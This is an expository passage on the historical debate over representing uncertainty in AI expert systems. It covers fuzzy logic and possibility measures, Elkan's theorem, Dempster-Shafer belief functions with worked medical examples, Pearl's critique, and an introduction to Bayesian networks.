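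The possibility of a yes-or-no statement is that of the most possible case in which it is true. The possibility that the temperature is above 39°C is 1, and the possibility that it is 38°C or less is 0.5. A second measure, necessity, is the degree to which the evidence establishes a statement, calculated as 1 minus the possibility that the statement is false. The necessity of "above 38°C" is 0.5. The necessity of "above 39°C" is 0, even though its possibility is 1, because a reading of exactly 39°C would also fit the nurse's remark perfectly.

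This pair of numbers can also express complete ignorance. If we know nothing about a statement, both it and its negation have a possibility of 1 and a necessity of 0. A single probability of 0.5 does not show whether someone has no information or has good evidence that the chances are even.

Possibility measures do not follow all of the basic fuzzy rules. The possibility of "A or B" is always the larger of the two possibilities, but the possibility of "A and B" can be lower than both. In their reply to Elkan, Didier Dubois, Henri Prade and Philippe Smets complained that people constantly confuse degrees of truth with possibility. Degrees of truth apply to vague statements when the facts are known, while possibility applies to yes-or-no statements when the facts are unknown. No measure of uncertainty about the facts can always be calculated for a compound statement from the values of its parts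 alone.

### Zadeh's case against probability

Experts state many of their rules in vague words, which Zadeh thought probability theory could not represent well. In *Is Probability Theory Sufficient for Dealing with Uncertainty in AI*, Zadeh (1985) gave the example "it is very likely that Mary is young" and asked how likely it is that Mary is not very young. The statement gives neither an exact probability nor an exact age limit. Zadeh treated "young" as a fuzzy set of ages and "likely" as a fuzzy probability, and argued that conventional methods could not answer such questions.

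Zadeh's 1994 reply to Elkan includes a harder test. Given that Z is very likely to be large if X is small, and not likely to be large if X is large, the problem is to find the probability that Z is large if X is medium. A table of conditional probabilities has no entry for "medium" unless someone supplies one, but a person would probably guess a probability between the other two.

Zadeh objected that the usual methods for expert systems could not handle vague conditions and conclusions, required exact probabilities, could not reason from rules with vague probabilities, and relied on unsupported assumptions of conditional independence. He claimed to have solved only some of these problems. Combining vague probabilities could produce an answer too vague to be useful, and it could require a lot of computation.

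The first complaint is the most convincing. The specialists who worked on MYCIN used phrases such as "lends credence to", and a programmer who turns such phrases into exact numbers adds precision the specialists never offered. But fuzzy logic needs numbers too. Someone has to decide that a temperature starts to count as "high" at 37°C and is fully "high" at 39°C, and an expert may find this no easier than stating a probability.

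### Vague words as probabilities

In *Probabilistic vs. Fuzzy Reasoning* (1985), Peter Cheeseman set out to use probability to solve the problems that Zadeh and others had said it could not solve. He blamed the disagreement on a narrow view of probability as only a long-run frequency, which is hard to apply to a single statement about one person. If probability is instead a measure of belief in a particular context, this difficulty disappears, and so does the gap that fuzzy methods seemed to fill. Cheeseman also argued in *In Defense of Probability* (1985) that AI needed no other way to represent uncertainty.

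One way to apply this to vague words is to ask how likely somebody is to use them. The idea is almost as old as fuzzy sets. Zadeh's *Fuzzy Set Theory and Probability Theory* traces it to a 1966 paper in which Loginov suggested reading a membership degree as a conditional probability. On this reading, the 0.6 for 38.2°C is the probability that a nurse would call that temperature high.

Bayes' theorem can then work back from the word to the temperature. Suppose the patient's temperature must be 37.5°C, 38.2°C or 39.5°C, with prior probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the probabilities that the nurse would say "high" are 0.25, 0.6 and 1. After the nurse says it, the three temperatures have probabilities of about 0.44, 0.30 and 0.25, so the probability of a temperature above 39°C has risen from 0.10 to 0.25. The possibility calculation showed only that such a temperature was entirely possible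 and not at all necessary. The probabilistic answer is more useful, but it depends on a prior that the possibility calculation did not need.

Cheeseman found that fuzzy and probabilistic methods represent these problems in exactly the same way, and that where their calculations differ, the probabilistic ones assume less. For example, the fuzzy rule for "and" takes the smaller of the two statements' degrees. If we read those degrees as probabilities, the rule assumes that the statements overlap as much as possible.

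Defenders of fuzzy logic did not accept that the two readings were the same. For Dubois, Prade and Smets, a man of 1.75 m can be tall to degree 0.5 even when nothing about him is unknown. Zadeh saw no need to choose between fuzzy logic and probability, since probabilities could themselves be fuzzy. *Fuzzy Logic and Probability* combines the two differently, by treating the probability of a yes-or-no statement as the degree of truth of a related fuzzy one. If the probability of rain is 0.7, for instance, "rain is probable" is true to degree 0.7, although "it will rain" is still either true or false.

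B. Chandrasekaran, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, agreed with Zadeh that judgments using words such as "bald" and "large" are neither simply true or false nor simply probabilistic, but he doubted that fuzzy set theory described them correctly. He argued that if it was a theory of how people reason, it needed psychological evidence, and the experiments he knew of raised doubts. If it described an abstract system, as arithmetic does, someone had to show that there was one general way to combine such judgments. When his group studied how physicians weighed symptoms, the way they combined the symptoms depended on the disease and the purpose.

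With Cheeseman's approach, we can check the numbers by asking a hundred nurses whether 38.2°C is high and counting the answers. It is less clear what observation would show that the right degree of truth in fuzzy logic is 0.6 rather than 0.5. But the counts would describe how nurses use the word "high", and a nurse who always calls 38.2°C "fairly high" is not expressing doubt.

### Dead and alive

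The basic rules can give wrong results when applied to uncertainty. In the 1994 debate, Christopher deSilva and Yianni Attikiouzel of the University of Western Australia gave the example of John Doe, whose plane has crashed in a remote place. Nobody knows whether he survived. If a program gives "John Doe is alive" a degree of 0.5, the rules also give 0.5 to "John Doe is dead" and to "John Doe is both dead and alive", which should have a degree of zero.

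No better formula for "and" would solve this problem. Suppose "alive" and "dead" each have a degree of 0.5. Then "alive and alive" should have a degree of 0.5, while "alive and dead" should have 0. A formula that uses only the two degrees combines 0.5 with 0.5 in both cases, so it must give the same answer and get at least one of them wrong. Probability theory avoids this error because it has no such formula. If two statements have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the probability that both are true can be anything from 0.3 to 0.5, depending on how the statements are related.

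The example concerns uncertainty, so it does not refute fuzzy logic as a treatment of vagueness. John Doe is either dead or alive, and a possibility measure would correctly give "dead and alive" a possibility of zero. The result is less strange for a vague word. If a temperature of 38°C is high to degree 0.5, it is also not high to degree 0.5, and many people would say that it is and it isn't. But a doctor's rule often mixes uncertainty with vagueness, and a program that stores both as one number between 0 and 1 cannot distinguish them when it combines them.

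Elkan tried to make a similar point with a melon. Suppose the evidence that it is red inside has a strength of 0.5 and the evidence that it is green outside has a strength of 0.8. Fuzzy logic gives "red inside and green outside" a strength of 0.5. Elkan thought the answer should be higher, because the two facts together strongly suggest a watermelon. Dubois, Prade and Smets correctly objected that probability would not allow this either, because two things can never be more probable together than one of them is alone. Elkan had defined a watermelon as anything with both features, but was treating the features as separate clues. Ronald Yager, another defender of fuzzy logic, offered an operator that strengthens the conclusion when both clues are favourable. This gives the result Elkan wanted, but someone still has to know when to use it.

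### Elkan's theorem

Elkan (1993) had presented an earlier version of the article, with the same title, at a conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. It included a proof that "a standard version of fuzzy logic collapses mathematically to two-valued logic", as Bělohlávek and Klir (2007) quote it in *On Elkan's theorems*. If that were true of fuzzy logic as people used it, statements in it could only be completely true or completely false.

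The proof uses the three basic rules and adds a fourth, that logically equivalent statements must have the same degree of truth. In ordinary logic, "if A, then B" can take either of these forms:

not (A and not B)

B or (not A and not B)

Let a and b be the degrees of A and B. By the basic rules, the degree of the first form is the larger of 1 − a and b. The degree of the second is either b or the smaller of 1 − a and 1 − b, whichever is larger. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.4, the first form has degree 0.8 and the second has degree 0.6. The fourth rule requires these to be equal, so no two statements can have degrees of 0.2 and 0.4.

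The same conflict arises whenever a is less than b and b is at most 0.5. Elkan repeated the argument with A and B swapped, and with one or both negated. Together these cases leave only pairs of degrees in which b equals a or 1 − a. Since a plainly false statement has a degree of 0, every other statement must have a degree of 0 or 1.

The proof works, but the critics rejected the fourth rule. The second form of "if A, then B" is another way of writing "(not A or B) and (B or not B)". In ordinary logic "B or not B" is always true, so adding it changes nothing. In fuzzy logic it can be only partly true, as at 38.2°C, where "the temperature is high or not high" has a degree of 0.6. Elkan had therefore assumed a law that fuzzy logicians had deliberately given up. Enrique Ruspini of SRI remarked that Elkan had merely found that fuzzy logic and ordinary logic are different systems. Dubois, Prade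 and Smets added that no fuzzy logician had seriously proposed the fourth rule in such a strong form. The reviewer of *Elkan's theoretical argument, reconsidered* (2001), a later reply, called the result almost obvious and the prize-winning paper infamous among fuzzy researchers.

The critics were right that the theorem does not prove fuzzy logic inconsistent. Elkan's 1994 version stated the equivalence openly as a condition, and he defended it by arguing that a programmer might naturally use it, perhaps by accident, when simplifying a set of rules. The warning is reasonable, because replacing one form of a rule with the other would change its degree from 0.8 to 0.6 in the example above, although the two look interchangeable. Many familiar laws still hold in fuzzy logic, but anyone who rewrites the rules has to know which ones.

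### Why fuzzy controllers worked

Elkan also based an argument on the systems people had built. He searched the abstracts of over 1.3 million technical papers from 1988 onwards and found no report of an expert system in regular use that relied mainly on fuzzy logic to reason about uncertainty. At a 1993 conference on applications of AI, three of the sixteen deployed systems used fuzzy sets in some way, but none used the fuzzy operators to reason about uncertainty.

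The replies named several counterexamples, and Elkan looked them up. One was a programming shell, another was a development environment, and a third was still under development, according to its published description. He called the work on CADIAG-2 impressive, but the papers he found reported only that it was in clinical trials. A search of abstracts could easily miss systems that companies used without writing about them, but the specialists who replied did not produce a clear case of a fuzzy diagnostic program in routine use.

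Fuzzy logic did, however, find use in controllers. Fuzzy control was first demonstrated in the 1970s, and industrial interest had grown quickly by the early 1990s. Matsushita used fuzzy logic in a camcorder to steady the picture, and Honda used it in the automatic transmission of the 1994 Accord, though the company called it "grade logic" in its brochures.

A simple fan controller shows how fuzzy controllers work. One rule runs the fan at 1,000 revolutions a minute if the room is hot, and another runs it at 200 if the room is mild. If 26°C is hot to degree 0.25 and mild to degree 0.75, the controller averages the two speeds, weighted by these degrees, and runs the fan at 400. As the room warms up, the speed rises smoothly. The encyclopedia entry *Fuzzy Logic* attributes the popularity of such controllers to this smoothness and to rules that people can easily read and improve by trial and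 error.

Elkan identified five things that nearly all fuzzy controllers had in common. They had fewer than 100 rules, and often fewer than 20. No rule used another rule's conclusion as its premise. The rules linked sensor readings directly to settings, without a model of the causes in between. Engineers or learning programs adjusted the numbers until the machine performed well. Finally, the controllers used fuzzy operators. Elkan thought the first four explained the controllers' success. When a small, shallow system makes a mistake, it is fairly easy to find the number responsible and change it a little. He expected other rules with adjustable numbers to work equally well.

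Hamid Berenji, who worked on fuzzy control at NASA, replied that fuzzy sets were the reason controllers needed so few rules. Each vague term covers a wide range of readings, and the controller fills in the values between them. Berenji also pointed to more complicated controllers, including one for a helicopter, in which the results of one level of rules fed into the next. Elkan accepted that blending neighbouring rules was an advantage, but the number of rules still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The best way to settle the matter would have been to test fuzzy controllers against similar ones without fuzzy sets, but nobody in the debate reported doing so.

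The two sides agreed more than their tone suggested. Zadeh wrote that fuzzy logic in the narrow sense, as a system of reasoning, played only a very minor part in fuzzy control. E. H. Mamdani, a pioneer of fuzzy controllers, thought their commercial success could not prove fuzzy logic correct, just as the success of computer circuits does not prove that George Boole's algebra describes human thought. Serchuk, in *Elkan's 'Paradox' and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic*, later rejected Elkan's division between controllers and expert systems, but still thought supporters of fuzzy logic had to explain why it was the right way to model vagueness and uncertainty.

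The success of fuzzy logic in controlling a transmission is weak evidence that it can diagnose an infection. The controller has sensor readings, and the engineers soon find out whether a gear change was smooth. A doctor has to infer a cause that nobody can see, and may not learn the answer for days, if ever. Blending the recommendations of different rules also makes less sense in diagnosis. A fan can run at a speed between the ones its rules recommend, but when the evidence is divided between two organisms, there is no intermediate infection to diagnose.

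## Dempster-Shafer belief functions

A laboratory smear may show that an infection comes from a gram-negative organism, one of a broad class of bacteria, but not which one. A program that uses probabilities must still assign one to each organism, and without other evidence it would probably make them equal. In *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, a chapter of the 1984 book on MYCIN, Gordon and Shortliffe object that equal probabilities make ignorance look the same as firm knowledge that the organisms are equally likely.

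Equal shares also depend on how someone lists the possibilities. Suppose a patient's jaundice has four possible causes (hepatitis, cirrhosis, gallstones and pancreatic cancer), each with a probability of 0.25. If a colleague lists viral and alcoholic hepatitis separately and gives the five entries equal shares, the probability of hepatitis rises to 0.40, although nobody has learned anything new about the patient. A defender of probability would answer that doctors know how common the diseases are. That answer works well for jaundice, but less well for a question on which there are no records.

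Dempster-Shafer theory lets a program assign support to a group of possibilities without dividing it among them. Arthur Dempster, a statistician at Harvard, developed the mathematics in the 1960s. Glenn Shafer turned it into a general theory of evidence in his 1976 book, *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*.

### Mass, belief and plausibility

The theory starts from a list of possibilities, exactly one of which is true. A mass function assigns each set of possibilities a number from 0 to 1, and these masses sum to 1. The mass of a set is the support the evidence gives to the set as a whole, not to any smaller set within it. Someone with no evidence puts all the mass on the full list, and splitting one possibility, such as hepatitis, into two does not change this.

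Two further numbers show how far the evidence supports a statement A:

Bel(A) = the total mass of the sets that lie wholly inside A

Pl(A) = the total mass of the sets that share at least one possibility with A

Belief (Bel) in A is the total mass on sets of possibilities that imply A, while plausibility (Pl) is the total mass on sets compatible with A. Plausibility also equals 1 minus the belief that A is false. The gap between belief and plausibility is the mass on sets compatible with both A and its negation. An ordinary probability distribution puts all its mass on single possibilities, so belief and plausibility are equal.

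Zadeh (1986), in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, compared this to querying a database. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company records only a range for each employee's age. Three of its ten employees are in their thirties, five are between 45 and 55, and two are in their sixties. The share of employees over 50 is at least 0.2 (the belief) and at most 0.7 (the plausibility).

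### A case of jaundice

Gordon and Shortliffe apply the theory to the four causes of jaundice. One finding supports a disease inside the liver (hepatitis or cirrhosis) to degree 0.6, so the set of those two diseases gets a mass of 0.6 and the full set of four gets the other 0.4. Another finding counts against hepatitis to degree 0.7, so the set of the other three diseases gets 0.7 and the full set gets 0.3.

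Dempster's rule multiplies every mass in one function by every mass in the other. Each product goes to the possibilities that the two sets have in common:

| | Not hepatitis (0.7) | Full list (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis or cirrhosis (0.6) | Cirrhosis: 0.42 | Hepatitis or cirrhosis: 0.18 |
| Full list (0.4) | Not hepatitis: 0.28 | Full list: 0.12 |

Cirrhosis now has a belief of 0.42, although neither finding pointed to it alone.

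Sometimes two sets have nothing in common. Suppose a further finding supports hepatitis to degree 0.8. Multiplying 0.8 by the 0.42 on cirrhosis and by the 0.28 on "not hepatitis" gives contradictory products that add up to 0.56. Dempster's rule discards them and divides the remaining products by 0.44, so that they again sum to 1. If K is the total of the contradictory products, the general formula is:

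m(A) = [the sum of m1(B) × m2(C) over all pairs B and C whose overlap is A] / (1 − K)

The range from belief to plausibility for each diagnosis is then:

| Diagnosis | Before the finding for hepatitis | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis | 0 to 0.30 | 0.55 to 0.68 |
| Cirrhosis | 0.42 to 1 | 0.19 to 0.45 |
| Gallstones | 0 to 0.40 | 0 to 0.18 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0 to 0.40 | 0 to 0.18 |

MYCIN's experts had objected to treating evidence for a hypothesis as also counting partly against it. Dempster-Shafer theory met this objection, since a finding that supports a liver disease to degree 0.6 gives no support to the alternatives. If two findings support the same hypothesis, Dempster's rule combines their strengths by MYCIN's parallel formula. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, Shafer (2016) traces this formula to the English clergyman George Hooper's 1699 article on the testimony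 of witnesses. The methods differ when hypotheses compete. In Dempster-Shafer theory, evidence for hepatitis automatically lowers the plausibility of cirrhosis, whereas in MYCIN evidence for one organism left the certainty factors of the others unchanged.

Dempster's rule also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. It would overcount the three Chernobyl reports from one phone interview, just as MYCIN's formula did. Shafer advised breaking the evidence into smaller parts that are independent, such as the accuracy of the interview and the accuracy of each reporter. Critics complained that this left the judgment of independence to intuition. Shafer answered that a Bayesian who treats two facts as independent relies on intuition too. That is true, but probability theory also offers a direct way to express how one fact depends on another.

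### How the theory reached AI

Dempster wanted to draw conclusions about unknown quantities from data without assuming prior probabilities. Shafer thought the same mathematics suited everyday evidence, and wrote the 1976 book to explain a conjecture about how such evidence adds up. Most readers overlooked the conjecture but liked the introductory chapters, which were abstract yet elementary and left plenty of work for others.

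Hardly anyone else published on belief functions in the 1970s. In August 1981, however, Californian researchers recommended them in three papers at an international AI conference in Vancouver. Jeffrey Barnett of the aerospace company Northrop gave Dempster-Shafer theory its name. Thomas Garvey and colleagues at SRI, the institute that developed PROSPECTOR, called it evidential reasoning. Leonard Friedman of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory suggested using it in programs such as MYCIN and PROSPECTOR.

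All of them had learned about the book from John Lowrance, a doctoral student in Massachusetts who had given a job talk at the Californian laboratories in 1980. Lowrance had received a copy from Nils Nilsson, who had got it from Richard Duda. Nilsson and Duda had helped design PROSPECTOR's method for handling uncertainty.

Researchers were enthusiastic about Dempster-Shafer theory before they had used it much. Gordon and Shortliffe thought it suited MYCIN, whose candidate organisms were mutually exclusive, but had not yet put it into the program. Shenoy and Biswas (1990), in *Belief Functions and Belief Maintenance in Artificial Intelligence*, observed that AI researchers seemed to like the theory's basic premises but were not sure how to apply them to real problems.

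### Too many sets

One obstacle was computation. A list of n possibilities has 2^n − 1 sets that could carry mass, which is 15 for four diseases and more than a billion for thirty. The five yes-or-no variables in the burglar alarm puzzle have 32 combinations, so more than four billion sets of combinations could carry mass, while the full joint table needs only 31 numbers. A program can ignore sets with no mass, but the number of sets it has to store tends to grow as it combines evidence.

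Barnett's Vancouver paper offered a solution for cases where every finding supports or opposes a single disease. The time needed then grows only in proportion to the number of diseases. But the method can't handle evidence for groups of diseases, and the ability to represent such evidence was the theory's main attraction.

Gordon and Shortliffe proposed keeping only the groups that doctors actually use, arranged in a tree. For jaundice, these are the four single diseases, the pair inside the liver, the pair outside it and the full list, which makes seven sets instead of fifteen. When the calculation produces a set outside the tree, their method moves its mass to the smallest set in the tree that contains it. The 0.28 on "not hepatitis" would therefore move to the full list. The plausibility of hepatitis, before the finding in its favor is combined, would then be 0.58 instead of 0.30, so part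 of the evidence against it is lost.

Shafer received a preprint of this work in 1984 and saw that the approximation was unnecessary. He and Roger Logan, a graduate student at the University of Kansas, developed an exact method for the same kind of tree and published it in 1987.

Shafer and Prakash Shenoy then showed that the possibilities do not have to form a hierarchy. Their method, local computation, groups the variables into small overlapping clusters and connects them in a tree. The program combines the evidence within one cluster, removes the variables that the neighbouring cluster lacks, and passes the result on to it. For the burglar alarm, one cluster could hold the burglary, the earthquake and the alarm, and two others could each hold the alarm and one phone call. The largest cluster has eight combinations and therefore 255 possible sets, instead of four billion.

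The method works for any numbers that satisfy a few axioms. For example, the order in which the program combines evidence must not matter, and the program must be able to remove a variable before adding evidence that does not involve it. Probabilities satisfy these axioms too, and Shafer and Shenoy pointed out that Pearl's scheme for Bayesian networks was a special case of theirs. Local computation therefore helped both methods, but belief functions still require more computation within each cluster. A cluster of three yes-or-no variables needs at most 7 probabilities but up to 254 masses.

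Nic Wilson, another researcher on belief functions, favoured simulation. A program draws one set at random from each mass function, finds what the sets have in common, and repeats this many times, discarding any draw in which they have nothing in common. Shafer warned in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* (1992) that this becomes useless when the evidence conflicts strongly, because the program discards nearly every draw. In the jaundice example it would discard 56%.

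### Zadeh's two doctors

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule also concerns strong conflict. It came from Zadeh, who also praised the theory. The publisher's page for Shafer's book quotes him describing it as "a natural, important and useful extension of classical probability theory".

In Zadeh's example, two doctors examine the same patient. One assigns a belief of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, while the other assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. Their diagnoses are compatible only if both are a tumour, and the product of the beliefs for that pair is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the other 0.9999, which belongs to contradictory pairs, and rescales the 0.0001 to 1. It therefore assigns complete certainty to a tumour, which both doctors thought very unlikely.

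Bayes' theorem gives much the same result with comparable inputs. Grosof showed in *Evidential Confirmation as Transformed Probability* (1985) that, for a yes-or-no hypothesis with no uncommitted mass, Dempster's rule is equivalent to multiplying likelihood ratios. If we treat the doctors' numbers as likelihoods and give the three diseases equal priors, Bayes' theorem also gives the tumour a probability of 1, because each of the other diseases has a likelihood of zero from one of the doctors.

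The problem comes from the zeros, because a doctor who gives concussion a zero has ruled it out completely. If each doctor instead moves 0.01 of belief from their favoured diagnosis to the other doctor's, the combined belief is about 0.497 each for meningitis and concussion and 0.005 for the tumour.

Shafer's book already contained another remedy, called discounting. If we trust each doctor only 90%, we multiply their masses by 0.9 and put the remaining 0.1 on the full list. Dempster's rule then gives meningitis and concussion 0.47 each and the tumour 0.01, with 0.05 left uncommitted. Someone has to decide how far to trust each doctor, but a Bayesian analysis requires that too.

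Philippe Smets, a Belgian researcher who had applied belief functions to medical diagnosis, preferred not to rescale, so that the contradiction remained visible. The example shows why a program should report how much mass it has discarded, but it is a poor reason to choose probability instead.

### Pearl's critique

Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, raised more serious problems, beginning with what the numbers mean. He interpreted the belief in a statement as the probability that the evidence proves it. For example, the belief of 0.42 in cirrhosis is the probability that the first two findings are both sound (0.6 × 0.7), since they would then rule out every other diagnosis.

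The probability that the evidence proves a claim is sometimes what people need to know. Pearl gave the example of a school timetable in a 1999 message to a mailing list, *Re: Bayesian Networks and Belief Functions*. One teacher has an 80% chance of being unable to work on Mondays and Thursdays. A colleague who hates working on Tuesday evenings wants to know the chance of having to work then because no other timetable is possible, and belief measures that chance. But someone repairing a circuit wants to know how likely a component is to be faulty, not how likely the evidence is to prove it faulty.

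Supporters of belief functions argued that experts did not have to supply numbers they did not know. Pearl showed that some ordinary partial knowledge cannot be represented by a belief function. Suppose half of a doctor's patients have a fever and half have a rash, but nobody knows how often the two occur together. The probability of each combination (both, fever only, rash only or neither) could be anything from 0 to 0.5, so each should have a belief of 0. "Fever", "no fever", "rash" and "no rash" should each have a belief of 0.5. Each of these four statements covers two combinations, neither of which has any mass on its own, so each statement must have a mass of 0.5. These masses add up to 2, but the masses in a belief function must sum to 1.

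If-then rules caused similar problems. Programmers usually stored "if A, then B" by putting mass on the statement "not A, or B". Suppose a patient is known to have either hepatitis, which leads to a certain complication with strength 0.9, or cirrhosis, which leads to it with strength 0.7. The belief in the complication should be between 0.7 and 0.9, but Dempster's rule gives 0.63 because the evidence proves the complication only if both rules hold. In one of Pearl's examples, replacing a single rule with four more specific ones lowers the belief from 0.63 to 0.06.

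The rules also formed the same misleading chains as MYCIN's, so learning that a sprinkler had wet the ground would increase the belief that it had rained. Pearl acknowledged that storing rules this way gives correct answers when the rules come from a complete probability model. The errors appear when some of the numbers are missing, which is when belief functions were supposed to help.

Belief can also be a poor guide to decisions. In another of Pearl's examples, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and she will pay Paul $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter tosses a coin to choose his answer. While the filling is unknown, neither heads nor tails guarantees that Paul will win, so the belief that he will win is 0. If Mary reveals the filling, whichever it is, one side of the coin guarantees a win and the belief rises to 0.5. Someone who acted on these numbers might pay to learn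 the filling, although Paul's chance of winning is 0.5 whether or not it is known.

Pearl conceded that belief functions suit the way people describe evidence. Someone who says "I think so, but I'm only 20% sure" wants the listener to find the statement more believable, and does not mean that its probability is 0.2. A belief function records this directly by assigning a mass of 0.2 to the statement and 0.8 to the full list of possibilities.

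Pearl suggested collecting evidence in this form and then converting it into likelihoods for use with Bayes' theorem. The likelihood of each possibility is the total mass of the sets that contain it. Support of strength p becomes a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − p), which is 1.25 for the hesitant speaker. Heckerman had found the same conversion for positive certainty factors.

With equal priors, the three findings in the jaundice example then give a probability of 0.45 to hepatitis, 0.30 to cirrhosis and 0.12 to each of the others. The probability of hepatitis is lower than its belief of 0.55, so we cannot treat belief as a minimum for the probability, although many users of the theory did.

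### The answers of Shafer and Smets

Shafer replied that Pearl assumed every statement has a probability. Suppose Betty says that a tree has fallen on Shafer's car, and witnesses like Betty have been reliable 90% of the time. Her report justifies a belief of 0.9 that a tree fell and 0 that it did not. The other 0.1 stays uncommitted, since an unreliable witness may still happen to be right. To calculate the probability that a tree fell, Shafer would also need to know how often such accidents happen and how often unreliable witnesses invent them, and he might have no evidence about either.

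In Shafer's view, people construct probabilities by comparing their evidence with a standard example. Bayesians compare it with a game of chance whose odds are known. Users of belief functions compare it with a witness like Betty, or with a message in a code chosen at random. Shafer had tried both approaches on his own house in Kansas, using clues from the ceiling, the crawl space and the neighbours to work out which of two rooms was the original building. He regarded neither theory as compulsory and judged each by whether it produced a convincing argument.

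Laskey's *Belief in Belief Functions* (1987) examines the example of a coded message. A spy reports on whether the enemy will attack, and we receive the word "banana". There is a one-third chance that the spy used a code in which this means "I could not find out", and a two-thirds chance that the spy used one in which it means "no attack". The belief that there will be no attack is therefore 2/3.

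Suppose that in the less likely code, "banana" can mean either "I could not find out" or "no attack". The belief stays at 2/3, because "banana" in that code still does not prove that no attack is coming. But for a Bayesian, the likelihood ratio in favour of a "no attack" report rises from 2 to 3. The Bayesian answer seems better, because a spy who had seen that no attack was coming would now send "banana" in either code.

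Shafer also rejected the principle behind Pearl's sandwich example, that a belief should lie between the values it would have after each possible answer. He accepted that violating the principle would be odd in a full probability model with only two possible answers, but thought it had little force elsewhere. His view is hard to accept in Paul's case, since Paul's chance of winning doesn't depend on the filling.

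The two also disagreed about a puzzle in which one of three prisoners, Art, Bob and Carl, will be executed, each with probability 1/3. Art persuades a guard to name one of the other two who will go free. Whichever name Art hears, Dempster's rule gives his execution a belief and a plausibility of 0.5. Under ordinary probability, his risk could be anything from 0 to 0.5, depending on how the guard chooses between Bob and Carl if Art is to be executed. If the guard chooses at random, the risk is still 1/3. Dempster's rule leaves no gap between belief and plausibility, even though Art doesn't know how the guard chooses.

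Shafer answered that Dempster's rule does not apply here, because the guard never names Art and so selects the information in a biased way. Careless use of Bayes' theorem leads to the same mistake. To explain when the rule does apply, he distinguished permanent links between evidence and a question from links that exist only on one occasion, such as Betty's remark about the car. Pearl, in *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, found this distinction hard to define and hard to test in practice.

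Smets instead treated beliefs as unconnected to any underlying probabilities, so a belief function could not be faulted for failing to represent partly known probabilities. Pearl objected that this would excuse the theory from representing most of what people know.

When a decision was needed, Smets converted the belief function into probabilities by dividing each mass equally among the members of its set. In the jaundice example, this gives 0.60 to hepatitis, 0.29 to cirrhosis and 0.06 to each of the others. The conversion solves the sandwich problem, because Paul's probability of winning is 0.5 from the start. It does not fix the result for Art, whose risk still rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever name he hears. It also brings back the equal shares that the theory was meant to avoid, though only at the last step. Shafer opposed the conversion because it implied knowledge that nobody had.

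Shenoy and Biswas judged Pearl's arguments inconclusive, but Smets agreed that using Dempster's rule blindly could be very dangerous. Pearl had hoped that people with working systems would test how much the problems mattered in practice. Lowrance, by then at SRI, and his colleagues Enrique Ruspini and Thomas Strat reported difficulties with conditional and dependent evidence, but they denied that these were the problems Pearl had described. Pearl invited them to publish their observations so that readers could judge.

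## Bayesian networks

When Pearl criticised belief functions in 1990, he had already spent about ten years on an alternative that used only ordinary probability. A Bayesian network consists of a graph and a set of small probability tables. The graph has a node for each variable. An arrow from "burglary" to "alarm" means that a burglary directly affects whether the alarm rings, and burglary is then called a parent of alarm. The arrows must not form a cycle. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values.

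Heckerman lists several people who arrived at the idea of Bayesian networks independently, including Sewall Wright in 1921 and I. J. Good in 1961. In the 1980s Pearl and others worked out how to read from the graph which variables are independent, and how to calculate probabilities with it quickly.

Pearl later described the change from rules to networks as modelling the domain rather than the procedures people apply to it. MYCIN's rules ran from findings to organisms because doctors reason in that direction. The arrows in a Bayesian network usually run from organisms to findings, because organisms cause findings, and the program can then reason in either direction.

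### Ten numbers instead of 31

The usual textbook version of the alarm puzzle calls the two neighbours John and Mary. The textbook chapter *Probabilistic Reasoning* credits the example to Pearl, and lecture notes from the University of Miami set out the standard numbers:

| Event | Circumstances | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | any | 0.001 |
| Earthquake | any | 0.002 |
| Alarm rings | burglary and earthquake | 0.95 |
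| Alarm rings | burglary only | 0.94 |
| Alarm rings | earthquake only | 0.29 |
| Alarm rings | neither | 0.001 |
| John calls | alarm | 0.90 |
| John calls | no alarm | 0.05 |
| Mary calls | alarm | 0.70 |
| Mary calls | no alarm | 0.01 |

To find the probability of any combination of facts, we multiply one entry for each variable:

P(B, E, A, J, M) = P(B) × P(E) × P(A | B, E) × P(J | A) × P(M | A)

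For example, the probability that there is no burglary or earthquake but the alarm sounds and both neighbours call is 0.999 × 0.998 × 0.001 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.0006. The ten numbers determine all 32 entries of the full joint table, which would otherwise take 31 numbers to specify. According to NTNU's lecture slides *Bayesian Networks*, a network of n yes-or-no variables needs at most n × 2^k numbers if no variable has more than k parents. With thirty variables and at most three parents each, that is at most 240 numbers, compared with more than a billion for the full table.

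The network needs fewer numbers because it includes assumptions about independence. Without them, we could still write the joint distribution as a product, but each variable would depend on all those before it. The last factor would be P(M | B, E, A, J), which alone takes 16 numbers. The network shortens it to P(M | A) because we assume Mary reacts only to the alarm. If Mary might also phone after feeling an earthquake, P(M | A) would be wrong, and the expert would have to add an arrow from earthquake to Mary's call, which would require two more numbers.

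Pearl (1986), in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, explained why the numbers should take this form. Suppose an expert connects three variables and states a joint probability for each pair. The numbers will normally be inconsistent. If the expert describes only two of the pairs, many models fit, and the program cannot answer every question. A table of probabilities for each variable given its parents avoids both problems, because any probabilities the expert enters define exactly one joint distribution. Henrion and colleagues point out that PROSPECTOR's designers never solved the problem of inconsistent numbers and therefore had to patch their formula when an expert's priors disagreed.

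### Reading independence from the graph

As the textbook chapter *Belief Networks* puts it, each variable is independent of everything except its own descendants once we know its parents. Pearl's 1986 paper gives a more general test for any two variables and any evidence. It depends on how the arrows meet along the path between them:

- In a chain, such as burglary → alarm → Mary's call, news about one end changes our belief about the other. Once we know whether the alarm rang, it no longer does.
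- A common cause works the same way. John's call makes Mary's more likely, but only until we know about the alarm that prompts both.
- A common effect does the opposite. Burglary and earthquake are independent until we learn something about the alarm, either directly or through a phone call. After that, news about one changes our belief about the other.

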